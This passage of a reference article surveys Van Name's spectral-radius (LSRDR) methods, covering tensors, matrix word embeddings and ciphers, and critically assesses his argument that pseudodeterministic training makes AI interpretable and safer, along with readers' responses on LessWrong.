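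For LSRDRs with real entries, Van Name observed a maximum fitness of √d for every d from 1 to 8, attained when X_j = RA_jS and SR is a perpendicular projection. He had no proof, but most of one is easy to give. For any vector v, the eight vectors A_jv are perpendicular to one another and have the same length as v, so A₁PA₁ᵀ + … + A₈PA₈ᵀ equals d times the identity matrix for any perpendicular projection P onto d dimensions. If the X_j are built from P, then ρ(Φ(X)) is d and ρ(Γ) is at least d, so the fitness is at least d/√d = √d.

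The same fact gives an upper limit on the fitness. A change of coordinates can make X₁ᵀX₁ + … + X₈ᵀX₈ equal to ρ(Φ(X)) times the identity. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that no real eigenvalue of Γ is larger than √(d·ρ(Φ(X))), so the fitness cannot exceed √d when the dominant eigenvalue is real. Van Name's description assumes a real dominant eigenvalue, and the argument does not cover a complex one.

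It also shows that P is not unique in this case. Every d-dimensional part of the space gives the same fitness, because all directions in the octonions are equivalent. Separate runs therefore reach the same fitness but may produce different projections.

In later runs, Van Name allowed complex numbers and required the small matrices to be symmetric, antisymmetric or of a third special kind. With at most one exception, the best fitness values appeared to be halves of algebraic integers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1. He took this as a sign of hidden structure. But every real number has algebraic integers arbitrarily close to it, so a numerical match is meaningful only if the polynomial is short and its coefficients are small.

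### Tensors

A tensor of order n has rⁿ entries if each of its n sides has length r. Van Name treats the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial p in r variables, where every term has n factors and their order matters. He then replaces the variables with d×d matrices A₁, …, A_r that maximise

ρ(p(A₁, …, A_r))^(1/n) / √ρ(Φ(A))

With n = 4, r = 10 and d = 5, this represents 10,000 coefficients by 250 numbers.

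When Van Name used random complex coefficients, he often found that a product of the trained matrices had zero trace unless the number of matrices in it was a multiple of n. When this happened with n = 3, products of one, two, four or five matrices had zero trace, while products of three or six could have a nonzero trace. He wrote in 2023 that he had no adequate explanation, though he thought one was probably within reach.

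A cycle is one arrangement that would produce it. Suppose the d dimensions fall into n groups, and every matrix maps the first group into the second, the second into the third, and so on, with the last mapping back into the first. A product of these matrices can map a group back into itself only if the number of matrices is a multiple of n. At any other length, all the diagonal entries are zero, so the trace is zero. A cycle also gives each of the n positions in a term its own part of every matrix, which should help in fitting a random polynomial. This explanation is this reference's own suggestion, and it does not show that training must end in a cycle.

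Van Name has also approximated tensors more directly, by writing each entry as a product of n small matrices and minimising the squared error. When most of a tensor's entries were zero and the rest were whole numbers, the squared error was often a whole number too. Repeated runs often but not always gave the same answer. He was unsure whether the method was new, but its format has long been used by physicists, who call it a matrix product state, and numerical analysts, who call it a tensor train.

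### Words

A word embedding represents each word as numbers, usually a vector. Van Name prefers a matrix because a word such as "bank" has several meanings, and he thinks a matrix has more room to keep them apart.

His matrix product optimised (MPO) word embedding gives each word, or more generally each token a, a d×d matrix f(a). The sum of f(a)f(a)* over the whole vocabulary must equal the identity matrix, which stops the matrices from growing without limit and spreads them over all d dimensions. For a text a₁a₂…a_N, training maximises

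ρ(f(a₁)f(a₂)…f(a_N))^(1/N)

The product is large only if the matrices of neighbouring words fit together well.

When d = 1, each word has a single number, and the best choice under the formula makes the square of that number equal to the word's share of the text. This embedding records how common each word is and ignores word order. Larger matrices can also capture word order.

Van Name proved that for the simplest text, in which each of n tokens occurs exactly once, the fitness is at most √(d/n) when d is at most n. In the proof, the squares of the matrices' sizes add up to d, so these squares average d/n, and the spectral radius of the product of the matrices cannot exceed the product of their sizes.

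For real matrices, equality holds exactly when there are n vectors u₁, …, u_n of length 1, spread evenly enough that u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_nu_nᵀ is n/d times the identity, and each token's matrix is

f(a_j) = ±√(d/n) · u_ju_{j+1}ᵀ

with u_{n+1} taken to be u₁. Each matrix thus links a token's own vector to that of the next token.

With d = 2 and n = 3, we can use three vectors at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). When we multiply the three matrices, the inner vectors cancel and leave (2/3)^(3/2) · u₁u₁ᵀ. The cube root of the product's spectral radius is √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is the limit. If we ignore order and give every token the identity matrix divided by √3, the fitness is about 0.58.

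The best embedding is not always unique, even for such a simple text. With d = 2 and n = 4, we can take any two perpendicular vectors for the first two tokens and any other perpendicular pair for the last two. Changing the angle between the pairs gives a different embedding with the same fitness. This example does not contradict Van Name's claim that repeated training of MPO embeddings often reaches the same fitness level.

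The theorem applies to texts in which no word repeats, but real texts repeat words such as "the" constantly. An embedding learns what words have in common from their many appearances in different contexts, and a text without repetition has none of these. The theorem therefore gives the same limit for any two such texts of equal length, whatever they are about. Van Name says that a full mathematical description is probably infeasible for the texts people use in practice. He offers the theorem as a sign that the method can be studied mathematically.

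He also reports practical difficulties. Embeddings with real entries are more likely to get stuck, because places where the gradient breaks down divide the space of possible embeddings into separate regions. Using complex numbers or quaternions helps but takes more computation. Starting real matrices with random positive entries also helps. Increasing d brings diminishing returns. In 2024, Van Name wrote that he could not train LSRDR-like models to do anything with language beyond a word embedding.

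### Ciphers

The method was originally meant for ciphers, but its published results are thinnest there. Van Name wrote that he had models that measure the security of block ciphers, and that the ones for AES were very easy to train. Searches turn up no figures from these tests. Cryptographers usually report how many of a cipher's rounds an attack can break (AES with a 128-bit key has ten) and how much computation the attack takes. Van Name has not published a result of that kind, or a score that compares AES with a random rearrangement of blocks.

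Without such figures, it is hard to know what easy training means. Van Name once suggested that if an algorithm works on simple ciphers but fails on complicated ones, its failure on a cipher is a sign that the cipher is secure. By that rule, a model that trains easily on AES would be evidence against AES's security, unless the evidence lies in the trained model's score. He has not said how to interpret that score. He did not fully test Circcash because he lacked the computing power.

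### Benchmarks and replication

When a reader asked how he knew that a related fitness function had only one local maximum, Van Name said that he generated random data, ran gradient ascent repeatedly and checked whether the result changed. If it never did, he presumed there was only one maximum. This is a reasonable first test, but its reliability depends on the number of runs, which he did not give. If one run in twenty would reach a second maximum, there is a 60% chance that ten runs would all miss it.

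Van Name has openly corrected some of his own observations. He first wrote that one version of the tensor method worked poorly, then repeated the experiments and found that it performed well. He also announced that he could recover original data from a trained model without distortion, then added that the matrices had probably just turned out diagonal, which would make the finding uninteresting. Other people could catch such problems sooner if they had his code, settings and run counts. Searches found no independent replication of any of these experiments.

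Searches also turned up no LSRDR results on standard benchmarks, such as the DIMACS graphs that researchers have used to compare clique algorithms since the 1990s, or the usual tests of whether an embedding places related words close together. Van Name's comparisons with other methods are mostly arguments about their mathematical properties. For graphs, the missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could hide cliques of various sizes in random graphs, run an LSRDR and a local search on each graph, and record how often and how quickly each method finds the clique.

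## Does getting the same model every time make AI interpretable and safe?

Van Name calls training pseudodeterministic if the fitness function has exactly one local maximum. Gradient ascent should then reach the same model from every starting point, and that model is the best one possible. His case for building AI this way has four steps:

1. If there is only one local maximum, the trained model contains nothing left over from its random initialisation.
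2. The model therefore depends only on the training data and the designer's settings, and it inherits the data's symmetries.
3. Such a model is easier to interpret. Nobody has to explain features that arose by chance, and mathematicians find it easier to prove theorems about problems with one answer.
4. Models that people can interpret are safer.

LSRDRs fit the definition only loosely. The four-matrix example has two local maxima, and Van Name says only that repeated training typically gives the same result. In a comment on another post, he was willing to accept very few local maxima instead of one.

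### The symmetry theorem

Van Name has proved the part of step 2 that concerns symmetry, for a model that works like a quantum channel. The model E turns a matrix X into

E(X) = B₁XB₁* + … + B_mXB_m*

The training data are pairs of vectors (x, y), and the fitness is the average of log(y*E(xx*)y), which is high when E sends x towards y. E's overall size is fixed so that it can't grow without limit.

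The quantity inside the logarithm is the sum of the terms |y*B_kx|². Replacing every B_k in the model E with B_k* gives a model E*. Because |y*B_kx| equals |x*B_k*y|, E does as well on the pair (x, y) as E* does on the pair (y, x). If swapping x and y in every pair leaves the data set unchanged, then E and E* have the same fitness. So if E is the only model with the highest fitness, E* must equal E. Van Name proves similar results for data that stay the same under complex conjugation or transposition.

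A small example worked out for this reference shows that the proof needs uniqueness. Let E use a single 2×2 matrix B of real numbers whose squares add up to 1. The data are the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same pair reversed, and the vector (1, 1)/√2 paired with itself. The best B has rows (0.19, 0.68) and (0.68, 0.19), and is symmetric like the data. The matrix with rows (0.33, 0.77) and (−0.43, 0.33) is also a local maximum, but it is not symmetric. Gradient ascent cannot get from there to the best B, because the entry −0.43 would have to pass through 0, where the fitness is minus infinity. With complex numbers, the entry can go around 0, and this second local maximum disappears.

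Van Name's experiments with this fitness function are consistent with the example. He could make pseudodeterminism fail only by using real numbers and a single B, and even then two runs had a good chance of producing the same model. For the other cases, his evidence of a single maximum again comes from repeated training rather than a proof.

### Is a unique answer easier to understand?

The objections from here to the end of the discussion of safety are this reference's own.

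An engineer can already make training produce the same neural network every time by fixing the rest of the set-up and the seed, which is the starting number for the formula that generates a computer's "random" numbers. This makes the network no easier to interpret, because it only repeats one arbitrary result. Van Name's condition is much stronger, since it requires training to produce the same model whatever the seed.

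Some leftover randomness is harmless, though. If a layer has 100 interchangeable neurons, listing them in a different order changes the table of weights but not the network's outputs. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the initialisation determines which one results. By the symmetry theorem's reasoning, a strictly unique optimum would have to stay the same under every reordering. All 100 neurons would then have identical weights, and the layer could do no more than a single neuron. So a useful network of this kind can't be pseudodeterministic in the strict sense. Van Name ignores changes of coordinates when he compares two LSRDRs, and it seems fair to similarly ignore the order of the neurons when comparing two networks.

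A unique model can also be hard to interpret. Linear regression, which predicts an output by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, usually has one best answer when there is enough data. But with thousands of overlapping inputs, few people could say what the individual weights mean. The weights can be misleading even with two inputs. Suppose the inputs (1, 1) should give 2 and the inputs (1, 1.01) should give 2.01. The only weights that fit exactly are 1 and 1. If the second output is 2.03 instead, the only weights that fit exactly are −1 and 3. Changing one output by 1% reverses the sign of the first weight, so someone who used the weights to judge what drives the output would reach opposite conclusions about the first input.

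Van Name supports step 3 by appealing to the mathematical idea of a well-posed problem, which he describes as a problem with a unique solution. The usual definition also requires the solution to change continuously with the data. The regression meets that requirement too, but its solution is so sensitive to the data that meeting it hardly helps.

Van Name's better evidence comes from cases he has largely worked out, such as quantum noise and the octonions, where a short formula gives the eigenvalues or fitness of the trained model. But those data were simple and highly symmetric. He accepts that random information in the data would survive training. A model of ordinary text has to absorb many facts that follow no short formula.

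Van Name also remarks that people can find the global maximum only when the fitness function is easy enough, so a model that reaches it should count as interpretable rather than high-performing. If that is right, getting a unique model may mostly indicate that the problem was easy. Forcing a hard problem to have a unique answer would not necessarily make the answer simple.

### Is an interpretable model safer?

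The fourth step depends on what the model is trained to do. Suppose a video site trains a recommendation system to maximise viewing time, and alarming videos keep people watching. If training were pseudodeterministic, every run would produce a system that recommends alarming videos. People might notice the problem sooner if they could interpret the system, but they would still have to choose a better objective.

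Reproducible training would have some safety benefits even without interpretability. The results of inspecting one trained model would apply to every later model trained on the same data with the same settings. At present, a developer who retrains a network has to check it again.

Van Name points out that pseudodeterminism would also help with unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. A developer who wanted a model to forget some dangerous documents could delete them from the data and continue training. If the end point doesn't depend on the starting point, the result would be exactly the same as a model trained without them. This follows from the definition of pseudodeterminism, and it is probably his most practical argument for it. The model could still infer the same dangerous facts from the remaining documents. He also thinks this method would require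 something other than neural networks.

### His case against neural networks

Van Name thinks that neural networks keep too much random information for anyone to understand them well, and that people should eventually replace them. He tested this by training two networks on the same data. Each example paired a random 32-bit string with another 32-bit string, and the networks learned to predict the second from the first.

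He then compared the two networks partway through, using the vector that the first few layers of each produced for each input. He shifted and rescaled each network's vectors so that they had an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. He turned each vector v into the matrix vvᵀ and calculated the L_2-spectral radius similarity of the two lists of matrices. A high score would mean that a linear map plus a shift nearly turned one network's vectors into the other's. The score was lower than for random vectors. He concluded that trained networks were "way too messy" to interpret.

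The choice of data undermines that conclusion. Random pairs have no shared pattern to learn, so each network could only memorise them, and there are many unrelated ways to do that. Photographs or text would make a better test, because both networks could discover the same regularities in them.

The comparison with random vectors also has a problem, by this reference's calculation. For a large number of unrelated vectors, rescaled as above, the numerator of the similarity formula hardly depends on how much their lengths vary, but the denominator grows as the lengths become more uneven. Two networks could therefore score below ordinary random vectors because some inputs produce much more activity than others. A fairer baseline would shuffle one network's vectors so that each is paired with the other network's vector for a different input. Van Name did not report doing this, and he gave no scores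 or network sizes.

Other findings also suggest that "messy" is too strong. Researchers have found single neurons that detect recognisable features, such as curves in images. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder can help separate them. In 2024 Anthropic used this method on its Claude 3 Sonnet model and found many patterns of activity that matched recognisable concepts. The initialisation may therefore affect where a network stores a concept without making the concept unreadable. A list of concepts would still not explain how a network combines them to produce an answer, so large networks could be hard to understand, as Van Name says, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

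Simpler models provide similar evidence. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) gives exact solutions for the training of models that closely resemble word2vec, a well-known word embedding. The models learn one set of directions at a time, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, until they run out of capacity. After training on Wikipedia, each of the leading sets corresponded to a recognisable topic. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, but Van Name's work on language has not gone beyond word embeddings either.

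He also objects to how today's models store words. He wrote that if he were asked to apply his techniques to GPT, he would rather have each word as a 64×64 matrix than as a vector of length 4,096. The matrix form helps only if the model is built to multiply the matrices together, as his MPO embeddings are. Rearranging a finished vector into a square would achieve nothing, because it would contain the same 4,096 numbers. In a later note, he described small experiments in making neural networks even harder to interpret.

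### What he concedes

When a reader asked whether pseudodeterminism meant sacrificing something else, Van Name said yes. He thought people would have to rebuild AI from the beginning, and he wasn't sure all of it would work. His models perform worse than neural networks at most tasks. He reported pseudodeterministic classification models with several layers, but had not managed to make pseudodeterministic versions of transformers or of convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

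Mini-batch training is another difficulty. Engineers usually update a network after processing a small random sample of the data, so one pass through a million examples in batches of 100 gives 10,000 updates. Van Name found pseudodeterminism harder to achieve this way and suggested that each update might have to use all the data, which would mean one update per pass. With the enormous data sets used to train modern chatbots, each update would then take a huge amount of computation.

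Adding layers may not be enough to close the performance gap. One of Van Name's non-linear models fits a quantum channel to the data, applies it to each input and keeps only the dominant eigenvector of the result. When he fitted a second channel to the outputs of the first, it typically left them unchanged. He took this to mean that the first answer could not be improved. It also means that stacking more layers of this kind gains nothing, whereas deep networks get much of their power from stacking. By 2025 he had generalised LSRDRs so that they behaved more like deep networks, but he did not know how far he could improve them without losing their mathematical behaviour.

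Van Name accepts the loss of performance and says that AI safety needs this trade for interpretability. He does not expect governments to ban unaligned systems, so he hopes AI developers will choose methods like his as those methods improve. But a developer under competitive pressure has little reason to adopt a weaker model voluntarily.

As a fallback, Van Name suggests that pseudodeterministic models could do narrow jobs or serve as the first few layers of a larger network. He expects greater use of narrow AI to slightly reduce the need for general AI. In the larger network, the first layers would be reproducible, but the later layers could still depend on their initialisation, and most of what people want to understand about a chatbot probably happens in those later layers.

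### How readers responded

In July 2023, Van Name told a reader interested in code-breaking methods that he was sure LSRDRs could help check the quality of machine-learning products, although he did not expect spectral methods to replace deep neural networks.

Other readers mostly asked Van Name to explain his work. One thought the word-embedding post might be interesting but found it too dense, and asked what an embedding of five words would look like on a chart. Van Name promised to keep the mathematical prerequisites in mind, but said he planned more posts at a similar technical level. Another reader noted that he had an original research programme and apparently no paid research position, and asked him to summarise the programme's aims and methods and say what kind of feedback he wanted. He replied with the history of Circcash and said he wanted investors and was willing to consult on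 LSRDRs.

In 2023, a reader who worked in software gave more detailed advice, suggesting that Van Name begin each post with the problem and the benefit, include the toy examples, and let people skip the hard parts. Van Name answered that neural networks contained too much random information and that his systems behaved more mathematically. He also made minor edits to two posts.

But the exchange had begun with a dispute about karma, LessWrong's voting score, and it returned to that subject. Van Name complained of massive downvotes and took them as evidence that the community disliked mathematics. The reader pointed out that his lowest-scoring post was then at neutral, with only three votes besides his own. Van Name replied that a score based on so few votes showed what was wrong with karma. He was right that authors can't learn what to fix from a silent downvote, but he could infer very little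 about a whole forum from three votes, and the reader had already agreed with him that the mathematics mattered. Van Name then insulted the community, and the reader accused him of trolling and downvoted much of the thread.

In 2025 a reader asked whether LSRDRs were meant to replace neural networks in general, what interpretability they offered, and how they compared with a transformer's word embedding. The reader added that even a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would be useful. Van Name gave his reasons for valuing pseudodeterminism and linked to earlier posts in which he had interpreted LSRDRs. He thought a comparison should also cover tasks such as evaluating ciphers and solving NP-complete problems in the average case. He did not provide the MNIST test or the transformer comparison.

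The reader said the answer had clarified a lot and suggested putting results before the mathematics. The reader also recommended recent work on tensor networks, which represent a large tensor as many small ones joined together, and said one group had trained such models on a harder version of MNIST and nearly matched neural networks while keeping the models interpretable. Van Name replied that popular things were usually garbage and that he did not want to collaborate with people who would not read his post, especially academics. He did not discuss the tensor-network work, although his own method of approximating tensors by products of small matrices belongs to the same family of methods.
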